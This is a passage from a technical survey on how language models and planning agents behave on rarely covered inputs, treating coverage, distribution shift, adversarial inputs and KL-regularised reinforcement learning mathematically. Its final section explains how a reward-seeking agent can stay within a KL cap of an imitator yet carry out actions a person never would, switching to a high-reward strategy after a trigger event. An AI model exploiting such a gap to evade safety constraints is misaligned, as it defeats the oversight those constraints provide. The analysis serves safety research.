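For a total of 10 bits, the right-hand side stays above 1 until N is about 2,800. Reducing it to 10% would take about 3 × 10^30 samples. The total usually grows with the length of the response, so the number of samples this formula requires grows exponentially with length.

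### Why coverage can improve faster than the loss

Chen and colleagues prove that models often do much better than this formula suggests. Log loss depends on how badly a model underestimates a response's probability, while the coverage profile measures only how often the model underestimates it by a factor of N or more. For example, a response that the source gives one time in 10,000 may be missing from the training data. A model that estimates probabilities by counting then has an infinite expected loss, but the missing response adds only 0.01% to Cov_N. Similarly, if a model has not learned some kind of problem, its excess on a solution may be proportional to the solution's length, but the coverage profile counts the solution only once.

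Training on log loss also directly penalizes poor coverage. If a model underestimates 5% of the source's responses by a factor of 1,000 or more, then on 10,000 training examples its loss would exceed the source's by at least about 10 bits on each of roughly 500 examples, or about 5,000 bits in total. To have the lowest training loss, the model would have to make up those bits on the other examples, and the chance of doing so by luck is negligible for any one model. A family with many different models is more likely to contain one that does, so more data is needed to rule this out.

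For a simple family with d parameters, Chen and colleagues find that Cov_N shrinks roughly like d/n with n training examples and depends only logarithmically on the length of the response, whereas the model's total excess can grow in proportion to length. In richer families, the relevant quantity is roughly the number of tokens that are hard to predict from the preceding text, which may be far smaller than the full length.

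These results assume that the source belongs to the family and that training finds the model with the lowest loss. If the family contains nothing close to the source, coverage can be worse. Coverage also depends on the training method. Chen and colleagues construct cases in which a single pass of plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training networks, produces a coverage failure proportional to response length. Some prompts produce gradients that grow with length, which forces the learning rate to be small, and the model then learns too slowly from other prompts. Limiting the size of each update removes the dependence on length. They suspect that Adam, a widely used optimiser, has a similar benefit, but have not proved it.

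### Tests on graph problems

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers that learned to write out paths through graphs. In one experiment, the paths had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate steps. Of the training problems, 94% were easy, 5% followed a rule too hard for the network to learn, and 1% had randomly chosen answers. At the end of training, the total excess was proportional to the path length, while Cov_N did not depend on it. They designed the mixture to produce this contrast, since the hard problems add more loss on longer paths but remain 5% of the data. The experiment shows that the effect occurs in trained networks, but it does not measure how common the effect is in ordinary text.

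The other experiment is more worrying for anyone who chooses models by their loss. Each graph had several valid paths. The training data used one rule to select a path in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%, and the network could not distinguish the two kinds of graph. Its excess loss fell throughout training, but its coverage improved at first and then got worse.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If a network gives each rule's path a probability of 1/2, its excess is 1 bit, and ten samples include the right path 99.9% of the time. If it instead gives the more common rule's path 0.9 and the rarer rule's path 0.1, its excess falls to 0.47 bits. A single sample is then right 82% of the time instead of 50%, but ten samples include the right path only 96.5% of the time, because they often miss the rarer rule's path.

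In the experiment, the excess and the coverage profile predicted the success of repeated sampling about equally well when N was small, and the coverage profile did better when N was large. Nobody can compute the coverage profile for ordinary text, because the source's probabilities are unknown, so Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between saved versions of a model. They compare each version with every other version, counting the test examples to which the other version gives at least N times as much probability. They then choose the version whose highest count is lowest. In the graph experiment, this picked a better version for repeated sampling than choosing the lowest excess did.

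### What coverage leaves out

The coverage profile only measures whether the model gives too little probability to the source's responses. A model that copies the source half the time and gives a harmful response the other half has a Cov_N of zero for every N above 2, and its total excess log loss is at most 1 bit. If we sample from this model repeatedly, we rely on the scorer that chooses among the responses to reject the harmful ones.

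A model with good coverage after its initial training can also lose it during later training. Huang and colleagues analyse REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning that makes responses more likely when they earn a high reward. They construct a problem in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. During training, the probability of that response becomes exponentially small while the average reward keeps rising, because other fairly good responses take its place. Progress then stalls for a very long time. A shortage of samples is not the cause, since this happens even with exact gradients.

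A penalty for moving away from the base model does not prevent the collapse. To let the model become nearly optimal, the penalty must be so weak that the model can also stop producing the best response during training. Huang and colleagues prove that it helps to measure the penalty from a recent version of the model instead, and to update that version repeatedly. Each stage can then use a strong penalty without keeping the model close to the base model.

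## What the average allows on rare inputs

A frozen model's excess log loss is an average over inputs, and one line of arithmetic limits how much of it can fall on rare ones. Suppose the excess averages h bits per input, and a certain set of inputs has probability p. Then

h = p × (average excess on the set) + (1 − p) × (average excess elsewhere)

Neither average can be negative, so the average excess on the set is at most h/p. A model reaches this limit if it matches the source on all other inputs.

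For example, suppose one input in a million contains a certain phrase, and each of these inputs has one right answer, a single token long. A model matches the source on all other inputs, but on these it gives the right answer a probability of 2^−20 and wrong answers a total probability of more than 0.999999. Its log loss is 20 bits on each of these inputs, which adds only 0.00002 bits to its average loss.

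Nobody would notice an excess of 0.00002 bits in a training run. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on artificial sources for which they could compute the exact Bayesian predictions. Their largest models came within 0.01 bits per token of those predictions. That is a very good result, but 0.01 bits is still 500 times the excess in the example. An average excess of that size allows the same fault on one input in 2,000.

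Log loss grows slowly as a mistake becomes more confident. Each extra bit halves the probability of the right answer, so lowering that probability from 1/2 to one in a million raises the loss on these inputs from 1 bit to about 20. The frequency of the inputs matters much more. If a model gives the right answer a probability below 1/2 on every input in a set, its excess there is more than 1 bit, so an average excess of at most h bits rules this out only for sets with a probability of h or more. To rule it out for a set that makes up one input in a million, we would need to know that the average excess is at most a millionth of a bit.

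One could train a model on a measure that counts only the worst inputs, but there is much less data for it. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) discusses one such measure, the average loss over the worst fraction τ of the distribution, and notes that only about nτ of n training examples carry information about it. If τ is one in a million, that is about a thousand examples out of a billion.

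The same arithmetic applies when people use a model on a different mix of inputs. The *coverage ratio* of an input is how many times more likely it is in use than in training. If no input has a coverage ratio above C, and the right answers have not changed, the average excess in use is at most C × h. If people use the model only on a set of inputs that had probability p in training, C is 1/p. *Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (2024) observes that learning from examples cannot in general minimise the worst-case loss unless the examples include every possible input. It proposes the weaker goal of a small average error under every sufficiently diverse distribution. Such a distribution cannot put most of its weight on a single rare phrase.

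### Learning from the first mistake

The limit on an online learner's large mistakes need not depend on p. The bound in *From SLT to AIT* holds for any inputs, however rare and however chosen. If a learner's total excess is at most 1,500 bits, we should expect at most 75 mistakes of 20 bits each, whether the inputs that cause them are one in a million or one in a trillion. The frozen model in the example makes its mistake every time the rare input appears, so over a billion inputs it makes about 1,000 mistakes, or 20,000 bits.

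But the online learner may be no better on the first rare input, because ordinary inputs can't distinguish between candidates that agree on them, as with the indoor photographs. Suppose a million equally weighted candidates agree on ordinary inputs, but only the true source ever gives the right answer on the rare ones. The first time a rare input appears, the mixture gives the right answer a probability of one in a million and incurs a log loss of about 20 bits, the same as the frozen model. After the mixture is updated on that answer, only the true source has any weight left, so the mixture never repeats the mistake.

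If the mixture doesn't receive the right answer, its weights don't change and it will make the same mistake next time. A deployed language model can learn from the right answer, but only within the same context.

The online bound for neural networks counts only parameter settings that nearly match a good one on every possible input. Bushnaq points out that the bound therefore becomes tighter if we can exclude some inputs in advance, for example if we know that a classifier will never receive images above a certain brightness.

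### A rare source and an imperfect network

Rare inputs often belong to a rare kind of text with its own rules. Suppose that training texts come from a mixture ξ of sources, that one source μ has weight w, and that the frozen network q differs slightly from ξ. Genewein and colleagues describe finding practical bounds on the difference between q and ξ as an open problem.

Li and Teng study what a gap of a given size can do. Let h be the gap KL(ξ‖q), measured over a whole text and not per token. They prove that

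total excess of q on texts from μ ≤ 1.58 × ( log(1/w) + h/w )

where 1.58 is e/(e − 1). For the exact mixture, h is zero and the limit is log(1/w). With w = 2^−20, that is 20 bits. For a network with h = 0.01, the term h/w is about 10,500 bits, and the theorem allows a total of about 16,600.

Even h = 0.01 bits is optimistic, because h is the total gap over the whole text. If the gap is 0.01 bits per token, a 1,000-token text has h = 10 bits, and h/w is then about 10 million bits.

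The term h/w is the earlier limit h/p with the source's weight w in place of the probability p. The proof needs a further step because the network may predict some texts better than the mixture does, and those gains could offset part of its losses on μ. Li and Teng handle this by imagining a hidden tag on each text that μ produced. The gap h then splits into three non-negative parts, for errors in the share of tagged texts, errors within the tagged texts, and errors within the rest. The errors within the tagged texts count with weight w, so they cannot exceed h/w.

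We still need to bound the damage when the network gives the tagged texts too small a share, r instead of w. Its loss on μ then includes log(1/r) bits where the mixture's includes log(1/w). Each halving of r adds about w bits to the average, but the network also gives the other texts slightly more probability, which offsets a little of the increase. Accounting for this offset gives the factor of 1.58.

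Giving μ too little weight can by itself use up nearly the whole allowance. A network that predicts like the mixture, but starts with a weight of about 2^−10,507 on μ instead of 2^−20, has a gap of only 0.01 bits. If one token rules out every other source, the network loses 10,507 bits on that token and then predicts perfectly.

### A fault after a rare opening

Li and Teng prove that the term h/w is unavoidable, using a predictor that goes wrong only after a rare opening. We can build such a predictor from the earlier example, in which each of roughly one million sources prints its own string of 20 bits and then zeros forever. The exact mixture loses 20 bits on the string and nothing afterwards. If we change its predictions after one of the strings so that each of the next N zeros has probability 1/2, each changed prediction loses 1 bit. Only one text in 2^20 begins with that string, so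 the average loss rises by N/2^20 bits.

With h = 0.01, N can be 10,485. On the chosen source, the predictor then gives each token a probability of 1/2 for more than 10,000 tokens, although a run of zeros is very easy to predict. The total excess there is about 10,505 bits instead of 20. Those additional 10,485 bits would also allow 524 confident mistakes in a row, with the predictor giving the wrong token a probability above 0.999999 each time.

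Li and Teng mainly measure error by the sum of squared differences in probability, as in Hutter's limits for exact mixtures. The coin-tossing predictor has a total of about 5,250 on this measure. Li and Teng's best upper limit for the same w and h is about 7,900, so no predictor could do much worse at those values.

In Solomonoff induction, a source whose shortest program is K bits long has a weight of about 2^−K, so the penalty can be about h × 2^K. Li and Teng prove that this happens for infinitely many computable sources. The proof requires openings about as improbable as the source, and it uses sequences that start with m ones, a zero and m patternless bits, then continue with zeros forever. With h = 0.01 and a 100-bit program, the penalty could reach about 10^28 bits. The approximate predictor still has a finite total on every source, as the exact one does, but the limit is too large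 to be useful in practice.

A rare opening can be an ordinary prompt. Genewein and colleagues report that for any source with positive weight, some prompt makes an exact mixture put almost all its weight on that source. People hope for this when they describe an unusual task to a language model. But a prompt that singles out a source of weight w can begin at most about a fraction w of the training texts. The mixture's predictions after that prompt are nearly perfect, while the average loss allows a network an excess loss of h/w or more on the same predictions.

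### The penalty averaged over sources

In the construction, one source in 2^20 has a penalty of 10,485 bits and the others have none, so the average penalty is 0.01 bits. This equals the gap h, as the average penalty must for any network.

Li and Teng prove a similar result for squared error, where the average penalty is at most 0.69h. This holds because, for any group of points, the mean squared distance to some location equals the mean squared distance to the group's centre plus the squared distance from the centre to that location. At each step, the mixture's prediction is the centre of the candidates' predictions, weighted by how plausible each candidate is at that step. Using the network's prediction instead therefore increases the mean squared distance only by the squared distance between the network's prediction and the mixture's.

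Averaging the limits for individual sources would not give this result, because no single network can reach all of those limits. Each source would contribute w × h/w = h to the average, so if h is 0.01, a million sources would give about 10,000 bits and an infinite list would give infinity. In the example with 20-bit strings, the same h means that at most one source in a thousand can have an extra loss of 10 bits or more after its string.

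The average-case result fails for Hellinger distance. Suppose one source always prints 1 and has weight 3/4, and the other always prints 0 and has weight 1/4. A predictor that uses weights of 0.74 and 0.26 instead has a gap of 0.00038 bits, but its average Hellinger distance from the source is 0.0037 higher than the mixture's. As the gap shrinks, this increase shrinks more slowly, in proportion to the square root of the gap.

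Li and Teng suggest that their results help explain why language models score well on broad benchmarks but still do badly on some rare tasks. They compare this to *distillation*, training a small model to imitate a larger one. Earlier studies found that distillation can improve average performance while worsening performance for underrepresented groups. The theorems show that a small average gap is compatible with this pattern, but they do not show that the gap causes it.

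In Feder and Urbanke's experiments, the gap was fairly even across the sources they checked. One family had nine equally common settings that controlled how strongly each token favoured particular successors. They tested eight-layer networks on four of the settings, and after 256 and 1,024 tokens the network was within 0.0052 bits per token of the exact predictor on all four. But each setting accounted for a ninth of the training texts, so the result has little bearing on a source that accounts for one training text in a million.

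### When the mix of sources changes

Most uses of a language model are neither a perfect sample of its training texts nor a single rare source. Li and Teng have a theorem for the cases in between. Suppose that no source is more than C times as common in use as it was in training. Compared with an exact mixture that has the right weights for the new mix, the network's average squared error, summed over a text, is higher by at most

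0.69 × ( √(log C) + √(C × h) )²

The log C term arises because even the exact training mixture would start with the wrong weights for the new mix. The C × h term comes from the network's own errors, which matter more if the sources they affect become more common. The table gives the limit for h = 0.01.

| C | log C | C × h | Limit on the extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
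| 10 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 1 | 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 100 | 129 |
| 2^20 | 20 | 10,486 | 7,900 |

The two terms are about equal at C = 1,000. When C is smaller, most of the limit comes from the changed mix, and that part would apply to an exact Bayesian predictor too. When C is larger, most of the limit comes from the network's imperfection.

If people use the model only on one family of sources, such as programs in a rare language, C for the average over that family is 1 divided by the family's total share of the training texts. A family that makes up one text in a thousand has a C of 1,000, even if each kind of program in it makes up only one text in a billion. The guarantee for any one kind of program is much weaker.

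The extra loss can be small even when C is large. Feder and Urbanke trained one network on sequences from coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias. They tested both on new coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 tosses, the network trained on all biases lost 2.293 bits more than the other, and the difference between the exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits. A smooth prior gives any single bias zero weight, so C is infinite here and Li and Teng's formula sets no limit on the extra loss. The extra loss is small because nearby biases lead to almost the same predictions.

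The choice of programming language also matters more when the network is imperfect. If changing the language raises the limit for exact Solomonoff induction by at most c bits, Li and Teng's limit for an approximate version also contains a term of about 4^c × h. With c = 10 and h = 0.01, the limit for the exact predictor rises by at most 10 bits, but the extra term in the limit for the approximate one is about 10,000.

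*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) measures the change in distribution differently, by *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average, over the training distribution, of the squared relative change in probability. It proves that a transformer pretrained on tasks of varying difficulty can predict at the best possible rate on every test distribution within a given divergence of the training distribution. If the divergence is at most 1, a set of tasks with a training probability of one in a million can have a test probability of at most about one in a thousand. A test made up entirely of those tasks has a divergence of about a million.

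Some experimental evidence also suggests that networks cope with a changed mix about as well as exact Bayesian predictors do. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), Genewein, Delétang and colleagues trained small networks on binary sequences whose statistics change abruptly, then tested them with a different rule for when the changes happen. Networks trained on one of the original rules performed much like the exact algorithm for that rule, and networks trained on another were slightly more robust than the exact algorithm for their rule. There is no formal guarantee of how the networks will perform in such tests.

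### The number of training texts

The theorems so far take the gap h as given. Li and Teng also consider a network trained to nearly minimise the loss on m texts. Some of its gap would remain even in the best network of that kind, and some arises because the optimiser doesn't fully minimise the loss. The probability that the gap exceeds the sum of these two parts by any fixed margin shrinks exponentially with m.

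The *expected* gap can still be infinite. Suppose the source is a single toss of a fair coin, and the procedure must choose between a model that gives heads a probability of 1/4 and one that gives it zero. If all the training tosses are tails, the procedure picks the second model, whose expected loss is infinite. With ten training tosses, this happens one time in 1,024. The probability falls as the number of training tosses, m, grows, but it never reaches zero, so the expected gap is infinite for every m.

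Squared error avoids this problem because a single prediction can add at most 2. Li and Teng therefore use squared error to bound the expected penalty, averaged over sources, by the same two parts of the gap plus a term that shrinks exponentially with m.

The term shrinks exponentially in m, but only once m is very large. In the proof, the exponent is proportional to m times the square of the probability of the rarest possible text. If there are 2^20 equally likely texts, the term does not start to shrink until m is above half a trillion. The multiplicative Chernoff bound, a sharper standard inequality, would replace the square with the probability itself and reduce the required m to millions. Even then, the training data would have to include every possible text several times, which is infeasible for human language because almost any twenty-word sentence is new.

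The result also requires the test texts to be the same length as the training texts. Li and Teng leave longer texts as an open problem and suggest that a network that keeps learning during use might handle them.

### Giving a rare family a fixed share

Since the limit depends on a family's share of the training texts, developers can improve it by raising that share. Li and Teng consider a new training mix in which a fraction λ of the texts comes from the chosen family and the rest from the original mix. The average penalty on the family is then at most a constant times

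log(1/λ) + h/λ

however rare the family was before. For a family that made up one text in a million, with h = 0.01, the two terms were originally 20 and 10,000. If developers raise its share to 1%, they become 6.6 and 1.

The corresponding terms are small for the original texts, which now make up 99% of the mix. The first is log(1/0.99), or 0.015 bits, and the second is h/0.99, which is barely more than h. If λ is one half, the terms are 1 bit and 0.02 bits for both groups. The same calculation applies to fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model on new tasks and mix in some of the original data so that it doesn't forget what it learned.

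This accounting assumes that the network reaches the same h on the new mix, but it may not, because the family may be difficult and the network has limited capacity. The accounting also omits the fact that the network's predictions become calibrated to the new mix instead of the original one. If the network generates texts without a prompt, about 1% of them will come from a family that should account for one text in a million. A user might notice this, although it barely affects log loss.

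Developers must also know which rare family matters and have enough text from it. They can sometimes write synthetic examples, and Li and Teng see their theorem as support for adding artificial data to training. But nobody can raise the share of a problem they haven't thought of. (An attacker may also choose inputs that were absent from training altogether.)

Developers can also change what training minimises. If they have sorted the training texts into categories, they can minimise the largest excess in any category instead of the average. The penalty in each category is then about as small as the excess there, with no division by the category's share, and the model does not need the category labels once it is in use. But again, nobody can measure the excess. If developers used the raw loss instead, training might concentrate on poetry because poetry is hard to predict, even if the model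 already predicted it as well as possible.

The other option is to minimise the average *squared* loss of whole texts, or a higher power, which makes one enormous loss count for far more than many small ones. With squares, the term h/w is replaced by its square root, so 10,500 would become about 100, apart from constants and a term that grows slowly with the length of the text. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because h now measures the excess in a different objective. But the best predictor is no longer the mixture. Under squared loss, it scales up each text's probability in proportion to its loss, so improbable texts get more probability than they should.

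### What training does with rare data

Li and Teng prove that a predictor with a small average gap can have an enormous excess on a rare source, but they do not show that gradient descent ever produces such a predictor. Their predictor treats one opening out of a million as a special case, and ordinary training does not encourage a network to learn such an exception. Training would also do little to remove one, because fixing the fault would lower the average gap by only 0.01 bits per text.

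*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about facts that a network fails to learn. The researchers mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. With 320,000 biographies, a model of 70 million parameters remembered almost none when they made up 25% of the training text or less, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. More training barely helped, and at a share of 20% the model still remembered almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

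Gu and colleagues explain this by treating the model's capacity as a fixed amount to be divided among the things it could learn. Storing one more bit about a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to how often the fact comes up. If the same capacity would lower the loss more when used for web text, a model that minimises the average loss stores nothing about the fact. Each size of model therefore has a threshold frequency below which it doesn't learn a fact at all. In their experiments, a model ten times larger could learn facts that were about 14 times rarer. They found similar thresholds for simple arithmetic on slopes, and for facts from Wikipedia in three families of published models.

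So training tends to leave the excess on rare material, where it adds least to the average loss, which makes h/p a realistic worry. But the excess on an unlearned fact is limited. For example, a network that has not learned a person's date of birth can spread its probability evenly over all plausible dates. If these cover 80 years, its excess is about 15 bits, far below the thousands that Li and Teng's theorem allows, and it isn't confident in any wrong date. Capacity limits therefore don't explain why a model would be confidently wrong on a rare input. Measurement is needed to find out whether trained models have such faults.

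The experiments also show that raising a family's share can do more harm than the theory suggests. With 1.28 million biographies and a 410-million-parameter model, a 30% share increased the loss on web text by 0.05 and reduced accuracy on other tasks by about 2%, yet the model memorized almost none of the biographies. This is consistent with Li and Teng's limit, because if the network learns nothing about the family, h already includes λ times the family's excess, and dividing by λ gives back the full excess.

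Making each fact more frequent worked better. When Gu and colleagues removed half of the biographies, so that the rest appeared more often, accuracy rose from near zero to 37% without unacceptable damage elsewhere. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies, accuracy was again near zero. In another experiment, with real biographies from Wikipedia, they added short entries listing only a name, a date of birth and an occupation. The model learned 20 times as many facts when the short entries equalled 30% of the original biographies' length, with no increase in the overall share of biographical text.

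## Inputs chosen by an adversary or by an agent

The limit of C × h on a frozen model's average excess in use, where C is the largest coverage ratio and h is the average excess in training, comes from a *change of measure*. This argument keeps the same errors and changes only how much each one counts. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in training, Q(x) its probability in use, and k(x) the model's excess on it. Then

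average excess in use = Σ Q(x) k(x) = Σ (Q(x)/P(x)) × P(x) k(x) ≤ C × h

An adversary can make C very large by sending the same rare input x every time, since C is then 1/P(x). If a prompt has 20 tokens and the source gives each of them a probability of 1/32, C is 2^100.

Suwandi shows that no multiplier smaller than C works for every pattern of errors, because all of the model's excess could be on the input with the highest ratio. (A particular network may make its errors elsewhere, and then C × h is too pessimistic.)

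If P(x) is zero, C is infinite and there is no bound. Two models that differ only on such inputs have the same expected loss, so a model with zero excess loss could still do anything on them. Most new sentences have nonzero probability, because the source could have produced them even though it didn't. A question followed by a string of random symbols might have zero probability. A network's response to it depends on how the network generalises, which the bound does not constrain.

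Even where the bound applies, it may guarantee only that the model imitates harmful responses. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) bound a model's average error on harmful subjects by dividing its overall average error by the share of training prompts on those subjects. If the overall average total variation distance is 0.001 and these prompts make up 1% of training, the average distance on them is at most 0.1, plus a term for the limited number of examples. But they define a harmful subject as one on which the source mostly gives harmful responses, so a model that stays close to the source will give harmful responses too.

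### An adversary against an online learner

The log(1/w) limit on total excess needs no coverage ratio for a Bayesian mixture that keeps learning. It holds even if an adversary picks each input after seeing all the earlier inputs, predictions and outcomes, provided the mixture is updated on the true outcome each time. The adversary's choices multiply the probability of the whole record by the same factor under the mixture and under the true source, so the factor cancels when we compare the two.

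The guarantee depends on w being positive, and an adversary can exploit this when there are infinitely many candidates. *Smoothed Analysis of Sequential Probability Assignment* (Bhatt, Haghtalab and Shetty, 2023) gives thresholds as the standard example. In the simplest version, each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the right answer is "no" below some unknown threshold and "yes" above it.

The adversary first asks about 1/2. If the learner gives "yes" a probability of at least 1/2, the adversary makes the answer "no", which puts the threshold above 1/2, and asks about 3/4 next. Otherwise the answer is "yes" and the next question is about 1/4. Each answer adds at least 1 bit to the learner's log loss and halves the interval that could contain the threshold. After 1,000 questions some threshold is still consistent with every answer, so the learner's regret is at least 1,000 bits.

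Random inputs are much easier, because few of them land close to the threshold. On random inputs, a mixture with a uniform prior over thresholds has an expected total loss of about 9 bits after 1,000 inputs. The adversary's advantage comes from asking about numbers with more and more digits. If there were only a million possible thresholds, equally spaced and equally weighted, the adversary could halve the possibilities only about 20 times.

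Bhatt and colleagues restore a useful bound by restricting the adversary. A *smoothed adversary* can react to everything that has happened, but must draw each input at random from a distribution that is not too concentrated. No set of inputs may be more than C times as likely as it is under some fixed, known distribution, so C is again a limit on the coverage ratio. After T predictions the regret is then at most a constant times

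d × log(C × T)

where d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which the candidates can give every possible combination of answers. For these thresholds d is 1.

The proof replaces the adversary's choice with a choice from a limited pool. Suppose C is 100 and there are 1,000 predictions, with 2,000 inputs drawn from the fixed distribution for each prediction. The proof links these draws to the adversary's choice so that the adversary's input is missing from them only about twice in a billion times. The adversary is then almost certainly choosing from a pool of 2 million inputs. A threshold can split that pool in only 2,000,001 ways, so a mixture over the splits has a regret of at most 21 bits. Bhatt and colleagues prove that a smoothed adversary can't force more regret than this, apart from a tiny term for the missed inputs.

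The coverage ratio C is inside a logarithm here, whereas for a frozen model it multiplies the whole bound. If C rises from 100 to 100 million, the frozen model's limit becomes a million times larger, while log(C × T) rises by only about 20 bits. This is a strong argument for learning during use, but running a mixture over every candidate takes a lot of compute. The paper's more practical method, which repeatedly fits a single best candidate, has regret that grows like T^(4/5) × √(d × C), so the coverage ratio is outside the logarithm again.

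### An agent that plans with its predictions

An agent can end up on badly covered inputs without any adversary, because its actions determine what it must predict next. Suwandi studies an agent that acts in steps, with the environment responding to each action. The agent uses a frozen predictor to compare plans and follows the one with the best predicted result. The rule that chose the actions when the training data was collected is called the *behaviour policy*. Under that policy, the predictor's gap from an exact mixture over environments is h bits per episode.

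The same change of measure limits the gap under the new plan to C × h. C is now the largest ratio between how often the agent takes some action after some history and how often the behaviour policy did. Nothing keeps this ratio small, and the search for a good plan tends to find histories and actions where it is large.

Suwandi gives an example, worked out here for an episode of 20 choices, each either 0 or 1. During training, each choice was random, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Every sequence of choices succeeds half the time, except 20 zeros in a row, which succeeds only a quarter of the time. The predictor gives the correct probability for every other sequence but gives this one a 3/4 chance of success. Since the sequence came up in about one training episode in a million, h is less than a millionth of a bit. The planner chooses the sequence with the highest predicted chance of success,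 so it chooses 20 zeros every time and succeeds about half as often as an agent choosing at random.

Underestimating an action can do just as much harm. Suppose the training data contain only a safe action, which succeeds half the time. Another action would succeed 90% of the time, but the predictor gives it a 10% chance. The predictor matches the environment perfectly on the training data, so h is zero. The agent keeps choosing the safe action and predicts what follows perfectly, but the agent's chance of success is 40 percentage points lower than it could be.

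The log(1/w) bound holds whatever rule picks the actions, but it covers only predictions about actions the agent takes. An agent that never tries the better action gets no evidence that its prediction about that action was wrong, so learning during use would not correct the mistake.

### When rare tasks and rare actions multiply

An environment can be rare too. If it has weight w in the training mix, its coverage ratio can be as high as C/w. Suwandi works out when the rarity of the environment and the rarity of the actions multiply. For any prediction, the coverage ratio equals the ratio for the actions times the factor by which the history so far has raised the environment's weight.

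Suppose an agent repairs computer programs, and one program in 1,000 is in a rare language. The agents that produced the training data used a certain command in one episode in 1,000. If a program's first line shows that it is in the rare language, that language's weight rises from 1/1,000 to 1 before the agent uses the command. Only one training episode in a million had both the language and the command, so the ratio for predicting the command's result is a million.

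If the agent uses the command before anything has revealed the language, the ratio is only 1,000 at that point, because episodes in all the other languages contained the same history and the same command. If the agent learns the language afterwards, the ratio rises to a million for every later prediction, because the history then contains both the language and the command.

Suwandi proves that this multiplication is sometimes unavoidable. For infinitely many environments in a Solomonoff-style mixture, the extra squared error can be about C × h × 2^K, where K is the length of the environment's shortest program. The result extends Li and Teng's to agents and holds even if the predictor must be computable.

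The multiplication also matters for collecting data. If a fraction λ of training episodes comes from a family of tasks, and the agent follows a certain policy throughout in a fraction γ of episodes, the ratio for that policy, averaged over the family, is at most 1/(λγ). Raising the rare language's share from 0.1% to 10% makes this limit 100 times smaller, but the command is as rare as before, so someone would also have to collect episodes in which an agent uses it.

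### How much a plan can lose

A single action that never occurred in training makes C infinite, even if the agent almost never takes it. When results are scored between 0 and 1, Suwandi avoids this problem by choosing a cutoff c and treating any branch with a ratio above c as lost. The error in a plan's predicted score is then at most

(chance of entering a branch with a ratio above c) + √(0.347 × c × h)

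The proof uses an intermediate environment that matches the true one until the agent enters a poorly covered branch, and from then on follows the predictor's distribution. The intermediate environment differs from the true one only in episodes that reach such a branch, which gives the first term. Its KL divergence from the predictor is at most c × h, which gives the square-root term by Pinsker's inequality.

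The bound holds for every c, so we can choose the c that makes it tightest. The table uses h = 0.0001 bits and invented probabilities of entering a poorly covered branch.

| Cutoff c | Chance of a ratio above c | Square-root term | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.019 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.059 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.186 | 0.191 |

A planner compares plans, so it can overrate the one it picks and underrate the best one. If the limit is 0.079 for both, the chosen plan's score is at most 0.158 below the best, plus any error in the search. "Best" here means best according to the exact mixture, which may not be best in the true environment. The limit is useful only if both plans are well covered. In the example with the 90% action, the agent's own plan is perfectly covered, but the better plan has no coverage.

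Neither term can be dropped. If a plan has a 2% chance of taking an action that never appeared in training, the predicted score can be wrong by 0.02 even when h is zero. For the square-root term, suppose a safe action succeeds 50% of the time and a risky one succeeds 40% of the time, but the predictor gives the risky one a 60% chance. If the risky action made up 1% of the actions in training, h is about 0.0012 bits, and the planner picks the risky action, which lowers its chance of success by 0.1. Reducing this kind of drop to 0.01 requires an h about 100 times smaller.

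A clear gap between the best plans and the rest makes it easier to guarantee that the planner picks a best one. For example, suppose the agent chooses from a finite list, every suboptimal plan is worse than the best by at least 0.1, and no ratio exceeds 100. The planner then picks a best plan whenever h is below about 0.00007 bits.

An agent can also fail completely in one environment while its average loss over environments is zero. Suppose two environments are equally likely, and one rewards the first of two actions while the other rewards the second. The exact planner is indifferent between the actions, so we can assume it picks the first. A tiny error in the predictor is enough to make the agent pick the second. The agent then always fails in the first environment and always succeeds in the second, so on average it does as well as the exact planner.

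Suwandi applies these results to Golden Handcuffs, a proposal by Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen for an agent that defers to a mentor when its best predicted score is below a threshold. Suppose scores run from −9 to 1, and the total variation distance between the exact and learned forecasts is at most 0.05 for every plan. The predicted score can be wrong by up to 0.5, since the range is 10. If the agent using the learned forecasts raises its threshold by 0.5, it will defer whenever an agent using the exact forecasts would have. But this adjustment controls only when the agent defers. In the example with two environments, neither agent defers, yet only one succeeds.

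### Staying close to an imitator

Developers often train a base model, which has learned to imitate human text, further by reinforcement learning to produce an agent. To keep the agent from over-optimising the reward, they penalise or cap KL(agent‖base model). They hope that if people would never do something, the base model will rarely do it, and the agent will rarely do it either.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this reasoning fails. Training on log loss makes KL(person‖imitator) small, and the cap makes KL(agent‖imitator) small, but keeping both small does not limit KL(agent‖person). Suppose a person never presses a certain button, an imitator presses it 0.5% of the time, and an agent copies the imitator exactly. Then KL(person‖imitator) is 0.007 bits and KL(agent‖imitator) is zero, but KL(agent‖person) is infinite.

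Log loss penalises an imitator heavily for giving too little probability to what the person does, but only slightly for giving some probability to what the person would never do. A reward-seeking agent can exploit the second kind of error. With a cap of 20 bits, the agent can always do something that the imitator would do one time in a million.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which uses Solomonoff induction to predict what a trusted person would do. Any program that imitates the person can be altered by adding an instruction to switch to a strategy with near-maximal reward once some event E has happened. Until E happens, the original and altered programs make the same predictions, so data can't change the ratio of their weights. If the added instruction takes Δ bits, the altered programs together have at least about 2^−Δ of the total weight. Once E happens, the agent can follow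 the high-reward strategy from then on with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits.

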